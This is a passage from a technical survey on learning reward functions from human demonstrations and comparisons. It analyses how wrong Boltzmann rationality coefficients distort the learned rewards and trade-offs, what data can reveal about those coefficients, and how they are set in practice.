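If the learner assumes a coefficient of 1 for both sources, the demonstrations alone imply a gap of 0.41, and the comparisons alone still imply 2.20. Fitting a single gap to all 200 choices, 150 of which are A, gives $\ln 3 = 1.10$, exactly half the true value. The fitted model predicts a 75% share of A in both sources, which is 15 percentage points too high for the demonstrations and 15 too low for the comparisons. Each error is about 3.5 standard deviations for a sample of 100. An analyst who trusted the coefficients would conclude that the demonstrations and the comparisons express different preferences.

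The table shows the effect of other assumptions on the same data.

| Assumed $\beta_D$ | Assumed $\beta_C$ | Estimated gap | Predicted share of A in demonstrations | Predicted share of A in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1845 (true) | 1 (true) | 2.20 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 71% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.24 | 53% | 90% |
| 0.1845 | 0.1845 | 5.95 | 75% | 75% |
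| 0.1845 | 5.42 | 0.41 | 52% | 90% |

Setting $\beta_D$ too high is much worse than setting it too low. At 0.05, the demonstrations alone would imply a gap of 8.1, but they have so little weight that they hardly change the estimate. No value of $\beta_D$ between zero and the true value raises the estimate above about 2.25. As the assumed $\beta_D$ increases above the true value, however, the estimate falls towards zero.

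This happens because the learner overestimates how much information demonstrations carry. With the true coefficients, a demonstration has a Fisher information of 0.008 and a comparison has 0.09, about eleven times as much. Assuming $\beta_D = 1$ raises the figure for a demonstration to 0.24 at the gap the demonstrations then imply, so the learner treats demonstrations as more informative than comparisons.

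Setting $\beta_C$ too low or too high causes large errors in the estimated gap, because the comparisons provide most of the information. Setting it too low by a factor of 5.4 gives a gap of 5.95, and setting it too high by the same factor gives 0.41. In the first case, the comparisons alone would imply a gap of 11.9, but the demonstrations, which now have the same coefficient as the comparisons, partly correct the estimate.

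A loss weight on the demonstrations does not solve the problem. With both coefficients at 1 and a weight of $w$ on the demonstrations, the estimated gap is

$$\ln\frac{90 + 60w}{10 + 40w}$$

This is 1.76 at $w = 0.1845$ and 2.16 at $w = 0.01$. It reaches 2.20 only at $w = 0$, which discards the demonstrations. A smaller positive weight reduces the demonstrations' pull towards 0.41 but doesn't remove it.

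*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people whose comparisons get noisier as a temperature rises. If they label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. In a small grid world, the paper's method for correcting a faulty reward function performed as well at a temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2. Noisier comparisons also contain less information, so a mismatch between the assumed and actual temperatures may not explain the whole decline.

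### With one source, only the scale is wrong

Had the learner received only one of the two sources, a wrong coefficient would merely have rescaled the reward. If the true coefficient and gap are $\beta$ and $g$ and the learner assumes $\hat\beta$, it infers

$$\hat g = \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\, g$$

Every gap is off by the same factor, so the learned reward function still puts all behaviours in the right order.

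Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for demonstrators who choose each action by the Boltzmann rule with optimal Q-values. Even with the wrong coefficient, a learner with unlimited data recovers a reward function that ranks every policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the same order as the true one. The result holds even if the person's coefficient depends on their reward function, but it doesn't cover other mistakes in the model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the result to the same cause as in the example, which is that an error in the coefficient multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant.

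This tolerance of a wrong coefficient is unusual. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in a learned reward function with a distance that ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. A wrong coefficient leaves this distance at 0. A wrong discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value, or a wrong model of how actions change the environment can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, however small the mistake. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions might rule some of them out.

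Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure error differently, as the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters. Under this measure a rescaled reward counts as an error, and for a single source with no prior, underestimating the coefficient is worse than overestimating it, the reverse of the usual asymmetry. Overestimating it tenfold shrinks the weights to a tenth of their true size, and the squared error is 0.81 times the squared length of the true weights. Underestimating it tenfold makes the weights ten times too large, and the error is 81 times that squared length. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart by this measure yet rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close yet rank them in opposite orders.

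The scale of a learned reward doesn't matter to a machine that only maximises that reward, but it does matter when the reward competes with something else. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that also receive a bonus for randomness in their actions, so halving the reward makes their behaviour more random. The paper derives the same factor, the true coefficient divided by the assumed one. Its guarantees for using a learned reward in new environments include an extra error term when the assumed coefficient is wrong.

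Hong and colleagues also show that a nearly correct model of the person can give a badly wrong reward in tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator whose action probabilities are almost the same as the model's, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This demonstrator differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. A wrong coefficient does not produce such errors, because it changes all the probabilities smoothly.

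Their positive result is more relevant. It bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by

$$\frac{2}{c}\times D$$

Here $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions under the true reward. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $c$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the log-likelihood, which the theorem assumes to be positive for every possible choice.

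The bound can be much larger than the actual error, as in the example where 60 of 100 demonstrations chose A. If the learner assumes a coefficient of 1, the true reward gap implies a 90% share for A, but the actual share is 60%, a divergence of 0.31. If the gap is known to lie between 0 and 2.2, the largest possible $c$ is 0.008, so the bound is about 76, while the actual squared error is 3.2. Since curvature is proportional to the square of the coefficient, the bound is weakest for noisy sources. With more than one feature, the bound does not apply to comparisons of this kind, because a single comparison gives no information about some combinations of weights, and the curvature in those directions is zero. Skalse and Abate also call the curvature assumption opaque. Hong and colleagues found no sudden jumps in the reward error in their experiments, but those experiments tested other flaws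 in the model of the person, such as short-sightedness.

### The trade-off between features

The guarantee for a single source depends on one constant multiplying the whole reward. Two sources have two constants, which causes the most serious problems when each source provides information about a different feature.

Suppose that the driver's recorded trips differ only in how much time they save, and the app's comparisons only in how calm the route is. Let $\theta_1$ be the true weight of a unit of time saved and $\theta_2$ the true weight of a unit of calm. The trips determine the product of $\beta_D$ and $\theta_1$, and the comparisons that of $\beta_C$ and $\theta_2$. A learner that assumes $\hat\beta_D$ and $\hat\beta_C$ therefore infers

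$$\hat\theta_1 = \frac{\beta_D}{\hat\beta_D}\,\theta_1, \qquad \hat\theta_2 = \frac{\beta_C}{\hat\beta_C}\,\theta_2$$

Dividing one by the other gives the learned trade-off:

$$\frac{\hat\theta_1}{\hat\theta_2} = \frac{\beta_D/\beta_C}{\hat\beta_D/\hat\beta_C}\times\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_2}$$

If the assumed relative coefficient is off by some factor, the trade-off between time and calm is off by the same factor. Each weight still has the right sign, and the app still correctly answers every question about time alone or calm alone.

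In the earlier example, suppose both true weights are 2.20 and each choice is between two routes that differ by one unit of the relevant feature. The driver takes the faster route in 60 trips out of 100 and picks the calmer one in 90 comparisons out of 100. If the app assumes a coefficient of 1 for both trips and comparisons, it learns a weight of 0.41 for time and 2.20 for calm. Now consider a route that saves three units of time but loses one unit of calm. The true change in reward is $3 \times 2.20 - 2.20 = 4.39$, after rounding, but the learned one is $3 \times 0.41 - 2.20 = -0.98$. The app therefore rejects the route, and the driver loses 4.39 units of reward. The true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one is called *regret*.

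Here the model reproduces the 60% and the 90% exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. When both sources recorded choices between A and B, the mistaken coefficients produced a visible conflict. More data only make the app more certain of the wrong trade-off.

Most pairs of sources overlap more than this. For small errors in the coefficients, the combined estimate is approximately an average of the two rescaled weight vectors, each weighted by the information its source appears to carry:

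$$\hat\theta \approx (I_D + I_C)^{-1}\left(\frac{\beta_D}{\hat\beta_D}\, I_D + \frac{\beta_C}{\hat\beta_C}\, I_C\right)\theta$$

where $I_D$ and $I_C$ are the total Fisher information matrices of the demonstrations and the comparisons, computed with the assumed coefficients. This follows from approximating each source's log-likelihood by a parabola around its own peak. The approximation is rough for large errors: in the A and B example with both coefficients at 1, it gives 0.89 instead of 1.10. But it shows when the trade-off survives. If both sources inform the features in the same proportions, the two matrices are multiples of each other and the estimate is a rescaled version of $\theta$. The more the sources differ in what they inform, the more the trade-off depends on the relative coefficient.

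Overlap may also explain why, when Baur and colleagues corrupted one of a learner's several types of feedback at a time, the other types usually compensated for the damage. The derivation suggests that they could do so only for features they were informative about.

The same distortion can arise within a single source if the person is more careful about some features than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own coefficient for this reason. A robot first collects ordinary demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features those demonstrations left unclear and collects more. The paper models the two sets with separate lists of coefficients and one shared reward function. With a single coefficient for everything, a feature the person overlooked at first would look like one they did not care about.

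### Simulations with a known answer

Ghosal and colleagues tested wrong coefficients with simulated people who follow the Boltzmann model exactly. Their environment is a 10 by 10 grid with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function assigns a number to each colour, and the four numbers form a vector of length 1. The learner considers only 1,000 such vectors, so it can compute the posterior exactly. It receives five pieces of feedback, all of one type, averages the reward functions under its posterior, and plans with that average. The main measure is normalised regret, which is 0 for an optimal plan and 1 for a plan no better than random movement.

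One study compared three settings: a default coefficient of 1, the simulated person's true coefficient, and one fitted to the person's earlier feedback on rewards the learner already knew. When the person was much noisier than the default implied, the default led to much higher regret than the other two settings, which gave almost the same results. When the person was more reliable than the default implied, regret was about the same in all three settings. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person decides when to halt the robot. In another test, with short-sighted simulated demonstrators, lowering the default to 0.5 brought the results closer to those with the fitted coefficient, and raising it to 5 moved them further away.

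A wrong coefficient can do harm here, despite the theorem that it is harmless with one source, because there is little data and the set of candidates is restricted. With only five items, chance mistakes can easily affect the data, and a high coefficient makes the learner draw firm conclusions from them. The theorem also requires some permitted reward function to reproduce the person's behaviour under the assumed coefficient. There may be none here, because every candidate has length 1, so the learner cannot compensate for a wrong coefficient by rescaling the reward.

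The fixed length also helps to explain why low coefficients did so little harm. Suppose that the prior is spread evenly over all weight vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. For each comparison, take the features of the chosen option minus the average over both options, and let $s$ be the sum of these differences. When the assumed coefficient is close to zero, the likelihood is approximately proportional to $1 + \hat\beta\,\theta\cdot s$. The average weight vector under the posterior is then approximately

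$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{data}] \approx \frac{\hat\beta}{d}\, s$$

If $\hat\beta$ is reduced further, this vector gets shorter but keeps the same direction. A planner that only maximises reward behaves the same way whatever the vector's length, so it can use the evidence in $s$ even if the learner models the answers as almost random.

Underestimation looked worse on a second measure, the squared distance between the average and the true weight vector. When the default coefficient was too low, this distance was clearly higher under the default than under the fitted coefficient. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to a reward function can leave behaviour unchanged. Shrinkage of the average towards zero is probably a better explanation. If the average points in exactly the right direction but has length 0.5, the regret is zero and the squared error is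 0.25, and as the coefficient approaches zero the squared error approaches 1. Adding a constant to every tile can change behaviour in a grid with a final goal, because it changes how much the agent gains by staying out of the goal.

More recently, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also found that slightly underestimating the coefficient worked better than overestimating it, most clearly with few demonstrations. This fits both results, because with little data the prior largely fixes the scale of the reward, so a wrong coefficient has to distort something else. With more data, a harmless change of scale can absorb more of the error.

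Underestimating the coefficient can add little regret, but on average it should not do better than using the true value. If reward functions are drawn from the learner's prior and the choice model is right, planning with the posterior average reward gives the lowest possible expected unnormalised regret. Jeon and colleagues found that the correct coefficient need not minimise expected regret when they varied the assumed rationality of a person's choice between types of feedback. But they scored the learner's whole belief over reward functions, and this optimality guarantee covers only the plan made from the average of that belief.

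### Three propositions about overestimation

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions, each with a short proof, to explain the asymmetry. All three describe real tendencies, but none holds in general as stated.

According to Proposition 1, if a person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every finite assumed coefficient, meaning that no other candidate makes the data more probable. Underestimating a perfect chooser's coefficient would then be safe. But the proof replaces the likelihood with its numerator, $\exp(\hat\beta\, r(c))$, and omits the sum over the choice set, which cannot be ignored because it also depends on the reward function.

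Two reward functions of length 1 give a counterexample. The true one assigns 0.8 to a red tile and 0.6 to a blue tile, while an alternative assigns them 1 and 0. A perfect chooser offered one tile of each colour picks red. At an assumed coefficient of 1, this choice has probability 0.55 under the true reward function and 0.73 under the alternative. The alternative fits the choice better because a larger gap in reward makes a correct choice more likely. Using it would lead to the wrong choice between one red tile and two blue ones, since the blue tiles are worth more under the true reward function (1.2 to 0.8) but the red tile is worth more under the alternative.

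Proposition 2 is that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed coefficient increases. The proof compares zero, where the posterior equals the prior, with infinity, where each choice is a hard constraint. It does not show that confidence rises steadily in between, and the same two reward functions show that it need not. If they start out equally probable and the perfect chooser picks red over blue ten times, the posterior is as follows:

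| Assumed coefficient | Probability of the true reward function | Probability of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 22% | 78% |
| Infinity | 50% | 50% |

The person's true coefficient is infinite, so every finite value in the table is an underestimate. A moderate underestimate makes the learner almost certain of the wrong reward function. At such a coefficient, someone with a small gap would make occasional mistakes, so the learner infers from the absence of mistakes that the gap is large. Only an extreme underestimate makes the learner cautious, which is the effect of low coefficients described in the proposition.

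Proposition 3 states that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function decreases exponentially as the assumed coefficient $\hat\beta$ increases. The proof shows that if the chosen option is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, its probability is at most $\exp(-\hat\beta\Delta)$. But the probability can rise over a wide range of coefficients before it starts to fall. Suppose a driver demonstrates a route worth 0.9 when the best is worth 1 and a thousand others are worth 0. The true reward function gives this demonstration a probability of 0.1% at a coefficient of 0, 7% at 5, 26% at 10, and less than 1% at 50. For demonstrations, which have large choice sets, a good but imperfect choice may therefore be evidence for a fairly high coefficient.

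The proposition is also about a likelihood, but the learner acts on a posterior, which depends on how well rival reward functions explain the same choices. In the example with 60 demonstrations of A out of 100, suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, one with A better than B by 1 and one with B better than A by 1. The 40 demonstrations of B are mistakes under the first candidate, but its odds against the second are $\exp(20\hat\beta)$. Raising the coefficient therefore makes the learner more certain of the right answer, even though the likelihood of the full record falls towards zero. Overestimation does harm when the mistakes outnumber the correct choices, as they easily can among five items, or when the candidates include reward functions with smaller gaps or different trade-offs that explain the mistakes better.

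### Erring low with two sources

Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating the coefficient when no accurate estimate is available. Their simulations support this when the person's feedback is noisy, there is only one type of feedback, and there is very little data. With two sources, the recommendation is incomplete because the trade-off between features depends on the ratio of the two coefficients, and setting one too low relative to the other makes the other relatively too high.

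In the example with time and calm, overestimating $\beta_D$ as 1 gives a weight of 0.41 for time and 2.20 for calm. If the app has the right $\beta_D$ but underestimates $\beta_C$ as 0.1845, the weights are 2.20 and 11.9. In both cases the app values a unit of calm 5.4 times as highly as a unit of time, although the driver values them equally. An app that followed the advice only for its comparisons would therefore reject the same good route as one that ignored it for its demonstrations.

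Lowering both coefficients by the same factor avoids this. Without a prior, it only rescales the reward. With the evenly spread prior and small coefficients, the average weight vector is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\hat\beta_D\, s_D + \hat\beta_C\, s_C\right)$$

where $s_D$ and $s_C$ are the sums of feature differences for the two sources, with each demonstration modelled as a single choice among trajectories. Dividing both coefficients by ten leaves the direction unchanged, while dividing only one by ten turns the vector towards the other source. A common factor is no protection against the error in the red and blue example, where the person was far more reliable than the learner assumed. It also requires a good estimate of the relative coefficient to begin with.

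Lowering a single coefficient is safe in fewer cases. Setting $\beta_D$ to 0.05 did almost no harm in the A and B example because the comparisons measured the same gap far more precisely. When a source is both noisy and redundant, a low coefficient does little harm and guards against overconfidence. When a source is the only one with information about some feature, a low coefficient inflates that feature's weight and a high one shrinks it.

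Ghosal and colleagues ran experiments with several types of feedback, but the results do not show how much of the damage comes from the ratio between coefficients. In one experiment, the learner assumed a coefficient of 10 for everything, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. Using the correct coefficients made a large difference. It made less difference in their main experiment, where the default of 1 was too high for demonstrations and too low for comparisons. Both set-ups got the overall level and the ratios wrong at once. Separating the two effects would require one experiment that multiplies all the assumed coefficients by a common factor and another that changes only their ratio.

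## What the data can reveal about the coefficients

Data can sometimes reveal that a relative coefficient is wrong, which reduces the damage the error does. The choice model limits what the data can reveal, because its only observable quantity is how often people choose each option.

### The missing scale

Only the product of the coefficient and the reward enters the Boltzmann formula, so multiplying the reward function by any positive number $k$ and dividing every coefficient by $k$ changes no probability. The data can't distinguish a driver who cares a lot about calm but chooses carelessly from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. More data only make the estimate of the product more precise. One source alone therefore never determines its own coefficient, and with several sources one number always remains undetermined. *Nested logit* (2026) reports the same result for an economists'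 model in which groups of options have their own scales. The analyst has to fix exactly one scale, however many levels of groups there are.

The usual remedy is to fix the scale of the reward weights by convention. If the data show that $\beta\theta = (3, 4)$, requiring the weights to have length 1 gives $\beta = 5$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. Bıyık and colleagues require only a length of at most 1, which also permits $\beta = 10$ and $\theta = (0.3, 0.4)$. The data would then set a lower limit of 5 on the coefficient but no upper limit.

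*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes two conventions from economics. One fixes the variance of the noise, which for the Boltzmann model amounts to setting $\beta$ to 1. The other fixes the weight of one observed variable, such as distance to school, so that the remaining weights measure how far a family would travel for other features of a school, and the scale of the noise becomes a parameter to estimate. If the navigation app fixed the weight of a minute saved at 1, the weight it learned for calm would be the value of calm in minutes, and $\beta$ would measure reliability per minute.

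A prior over reward functions also sets a scale, but a coefficient estimated this way partly reflects the prior. Baur and colleagues suggest that a learner could infer the noise parameters under plausible priors. Their prior for the reward of each step is a normal distribution with variance 1. With one source of data and a vague prior on the coefficient, doubling the standard deviation of the reward prior would roughly halve the inferred coefficient, even if the person's choices stayed the same.

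### What a second source adds

If demonstrations and comparisons bear on the same reward gap $g$, their log-odds are $L_D = \beta_D\, g$ and $L_C = \beta_C\, g$. Dividing one by the other removes the gap:

$$\frac{\beta_D}{\beta_C} = \frac{L_D}{L_C}$$

This is why the shares of 60% and 90% in the earlier example fix the ratio at 0.18 but not the gap itself.

Transport researchers have long used the same idea to combine records of real trips with survey answers about hypothetical ones. *Multitask Learning Deep Neural Networks to Combine Revealed and Stated Preference Data* (2019) describes the common assumption that the noise in the two sources differs by one scale factor. Here the trips are demonstrations and the survey answers are comparisons. If travellers give each feature the same weight in both sources, the scale factor is the relative coefficient.

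If the two sources share several features, we can also test the assumption of a common reward. With $d$ shared features, the sources determine $2d$ products of a coefficient and a weight. There are $d$ weights and two coefficients, but the scale is free, so only $d + 1$ unknowns remain and $d - 1$ equations are left over. Suppose the demonstrations give products of 0.4 for time and 0.4 for calm, and the comparisons give 2 and 1. The ratio of the demonstration coefficient to the comparison coefficient would have to be 0.2 for time and 0.4 for calm, so no single ratio fits. Either the driver wants different things in the two settings, or her reliability depends on the feature. With only one shared feature, this test is impossible, because some positive ratio fits any two shares on the same side of 50%.

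Both sources also have to be noisy without being random. The standard error of the log-odds $L$ after $n$ choices is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of the better option. Dividing by $L$ gives the relative error:

| Coefficient times gap | Share choosing the better option | Relative error after 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 63% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 7% |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 5% |
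| 5 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | usually no mistakes, so only a lower limit |

Two sources with products of 1 and 2.4 would give the ratio of their coefficients to within about 9%. If one source looks random and the other does not, the data still show that the first has a much smaller coefficient. If both look random, perhaps because the person does not care about the difference, any ratio fits. Two perfect records also do not determine the ratio, because a thousand answers without a mistake suggest only that the product is at least about 5.8.

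### Data that leave the ratio open

In the earlier example, the driver's trips varied only in time and the app's questions only in calm. Because the two sources had no reward difference in common, the data could not show that the learned weights of 0.41 and 2.20 should have been equal. A few questions that vary both features would solve this. If the app asks her to choose between a route that is one unit faster and one that is one unit calmer, its model predicts that she will choose the calmer route 86% of the time. She will choose it only half the time, and twenty answers would usually be enough to reveal the error.

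Demonstrations that never vary, such as a driver taking the same road every morning, cause a different problem. If the comparisons also rank that road highest, the likelihood keeps rising with $\beta_D$, so the data again set only a lower limit on $\beta_D$. If the comparisons rank it second, some finite coefficient fits best, but it may fit badly. In the earlier example, where the chosen route is worth 0.9, the best is worth 1 and a thousand others are worth 0, no value of $\beta_D$ gives the chosen route a probability above 27%. A bad fit could mean that the driver chooses out of habit, or that her comparisons and her trips follow different rewards.

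A flexible reward model can hide such conflicts. Suppose the demonstrations cover motorways and the comparisons cover city streets. A neural network could multiply all its motorway rewards by $k$ while the learner divides $\beta_D$ by $k$, and the fit to both sources would stay the same. In theory the sources always overlap, because a demonstration is a choice from all trajectories, including those on city streets. But a finite dataset contains no demonstrations of most of those trajectories, so the link between motorway and city-street rewards depends largely on how the network generalises.

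Training a separate reward model for each source removes the link, since each model then has its own arbitrary scale. Averaging these models sets a relative coefficient by accident. Baur and colleagues compared this approach with joint training. In one grid world, the average of separately trained models scored 54.9 and the jointly trained model scored 100, where 100 is near-optimal performance. The researchers attribute the difference partly to mismatched scales and partly to information that only joint training can combine.

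### Units and lengths

The coefficient multiplies the reward, so its value depends on the unit of reward. Fixing the reward weights to unit length does not remove this dependence, because the length changes with the units of the features. Suppose the data give products of $\beta$ and the weights equal to 0.05 for each minute saved and 1 for each unit of calm. The vector of products has length 1.00, so $\beta$ is 1.00. If the app records time in hours, the first product becomes 3, and the length and $\beta$ both become 3.16, although the driver's choices are the same. The relative coefficient is unaffected as long as both sources use the same features.

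The relative coefficient changes if the learner measures reward differently for demonstrations and comparisons. A coefficient of 0.5 on the total reward of a 100-step trajectory is equivalent to a coefficient of 50 on its average reward per step. Using totals for demonstrations and averages for comparisons would therefore shift the relative coefficient by a factor of 100.

Length affects the coefficient even when demonstrations and comparisons are both scored by total reward. If one behaviour earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, the gap is 5 after 50 steps and 100 after 1,000. A person who picks the better behaviour 90% of the time in both cases has a coefficient of 0.44 at 50 steps and 0.022 at 1,000. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains on segments of at most 50 steps and turns each demonstration into a preference for it over random behaviour. Its formal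 model assumes an infinite coefficient, so only the sign of each gap matters and length has no effect. A finite coefficient estimated on short segments may not hold for full demonstrations.

Discounting adds another mismatch. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 100 of a full demonstration counts for 37% of its value, but the same reward counts in full in a segment that starts at that step.

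The difference is larger still when the learner models a demonstration one action at a time and a comparison as a choice between whole trajectories, as both Ghosal and colleagues and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* do. Suppose a demonstration has 50 steps, each with one good action and one that earns 0.1 less reward. At $\beta_D = 10$, the person takes the worse action 27% of the time, making about 13 mistakes and losing 1.3 in reward. At $\beta_C = 10$, the same person would prefer this trajectory to a faultless one only about once in 440,000 comparisons. Equal coefficients here imply that the person often errs when demonstrating but almost never when comparing, so using one default value for both sources is not a neutral assumption.

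A coefficient also depends on what the reward model leaves out. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that econometricians often assume people choose optimally, and that their choices only look random because the observer sees less than they do. If the driver avoids the motorway in rain and the app does not record the weather, her trips will look erratic and $\beta_D$ will be low. Adding rain to the features would raise it. Her comparisons may have a higher coefficient simply because the screen shows her all the app's data on both routes.

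### Ambiguity beyond the scale

Even a learner that knew both coefficients and had unlimited data could not always recover the whole reward function. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward would leave each type of data the same. For Boltzmann demonstrations, there are two. The first is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. These additions cancel along a trajectory and never change which action is better. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

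The second freedom can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a bridge is open half the time. One reward function gives 1 for finding it open and −1 for finding it closed, while another gives 0 for both. Trying the bridge is worth 0 on average under both functions, so we can't tell them apart from the driver's trips. If repairs keep the bridge open 90% of the time, the attempt is worth 0.8 on average under the first function and still 0 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a reward function learned from demonstrations can be as wrong as possible under new dynamics, even if the choice model was exactly right and the change is small.

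Comparisons of complete trajectories settle the bridge question, because the driver can compare a trip when the bridge was open with one when it was closed. With unlimited data and a known coefficient, these comparisons determine the reward function except for potential shaping that assigns the same potential to every possible starting state, and the rewards of steps that can never occur.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either one alone, provided each determines something the other does not. Demonstrations and comparisons of complete trajectories do not meet this condition within a single environment, because unlimited comparisons already determine everything about the reward that demonstrated trajectories could. In this limit, the demonstrations add only the value of $\beta_D$, or of the relative coefficient if $\beta_C$ is also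 unknown. They help with learning the reward when datasets are finite or include data from other environments.

When outcomes are random, the learner also needs to know the probability of each outcome to find the relative coefficient. The driver's trips depend on the average reward of trying the bridge, while her comparisons concern particular outcomes, so the learner needs the probabilities to relate the two. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes feedback that could avoid this step, in which a person compares two whole sets of trajectories produced by other agents. This comparison can depend directly on average rewards.

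### Separating what people want from how they choose

All these results assume the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. The observer also has no policy that guarantees low regret, since for every policy some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest regret possible.

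According to Armstrong and Mindermann, preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because some very simple explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and succeeds perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of human goals and biases would take longer to describe than either of these.

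That last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so even its shortest description may contain a reasonable account that is very long. A second argument does not depend on this conjecture. For any explanation of the behaviour, we can negate the reward function and replace the planner with one that seeks low reward where the original sought high reward. The new explanation produces identical behaviour and is about equally simple, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a person's goals to their exact opposite.

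In the Boltzmann model, changing the sign of both the coefficient and the reward leaves the choice probabilities the same, since $\beta r = (-\beta)(-r)$. Adding a second source of data does not remove this ambiguity. If the driver's trips favour the motorway and her answers favour the quiet road, a shared reward requires one of the two coefficients to be negative, but we cannot tell which from the choice frequencies.

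The model avoids the problem by assuming that the coefficients are positive, so that people tend to choose what they want. It also assumes that errors depend only on differences in reward, that the coefficient is constant within a source, and that the learner knows the choice sets and the consequences of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as roughly rational and a learner cannot infer them from observation alone. They consider the Boltzmann rule too strong because it allows no systematic bias.

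Observed behaviour may not contradict these assumptions even when they are wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. If a driver avoids the motorway because she wrongly thinks it is closed, the model can fit her behaviour perfectly by treating her as someone who dislikes motorways. The data can reveal a misfit only if the reward is restricted further, for example to a short list of features or by requiring it to match the reward for another source.

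Weaker assumptions about how people behave limit what an observer can infer about their reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that their average regret shrinks towards zero, their behaviour generally reveals the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions rank. Under the Boltzmann rule, the paper can bound the error in the learned reward. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner with the right type of planner often did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule, even when the planner's parameters were wrong. Learning the planner from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and met serious practical difficulties.

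Outside information about either the planner or the reward can help a learner infer the other. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), anyone who knows a person's planner and behaviour can deduce their preferences, although the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe still apply. If a person instead acts on a reward function that the learner already knows, the scale and sign are fixed, and the learner can infer the coefficient directly from the person's choices. Using that coefficient to learn the person's own reward requires assuming that they pursue their own goals as reliably as the ones they were given.

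## Methods for estimating the coefficients

### Defaults and tuning

Most reward-learning systems do not estimate a coefficient. The simplest option is to leave it out of the formula, which fixes it at 1. According to Ghosal and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, when they trained agents from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues did the same in 2018, when they combined comparisons with demonstrations to train agents to play Atari games. Ramachandran and Amir, Bıyık and colleagues, and Jeon and colleagues kept the coefficient in their formulas but gave it a fixed value, often chosen by rule of thumb.

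*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) still follows this convention, learning separate reward weights for each annotator with every coefficient set to 1. If the weights can take any size, a careful annotator ends up with larger ones, so the weights mix how much someone cares with how reliably they choose. This does little harm in Freedman's system because it uses each annotator's reward model to rank candidate answers, then combines the rankings by voting, and a ranking does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The mixing would matter if the system added up the rewards instead.

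A designer can also tune the coefficient. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık's thesis, describes $\beta_D$ as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen outside the learning procedure. Designers usually choose a hyperparameter by training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. This needs no extra feedback, but the chosen value depends heavily on which score is used.

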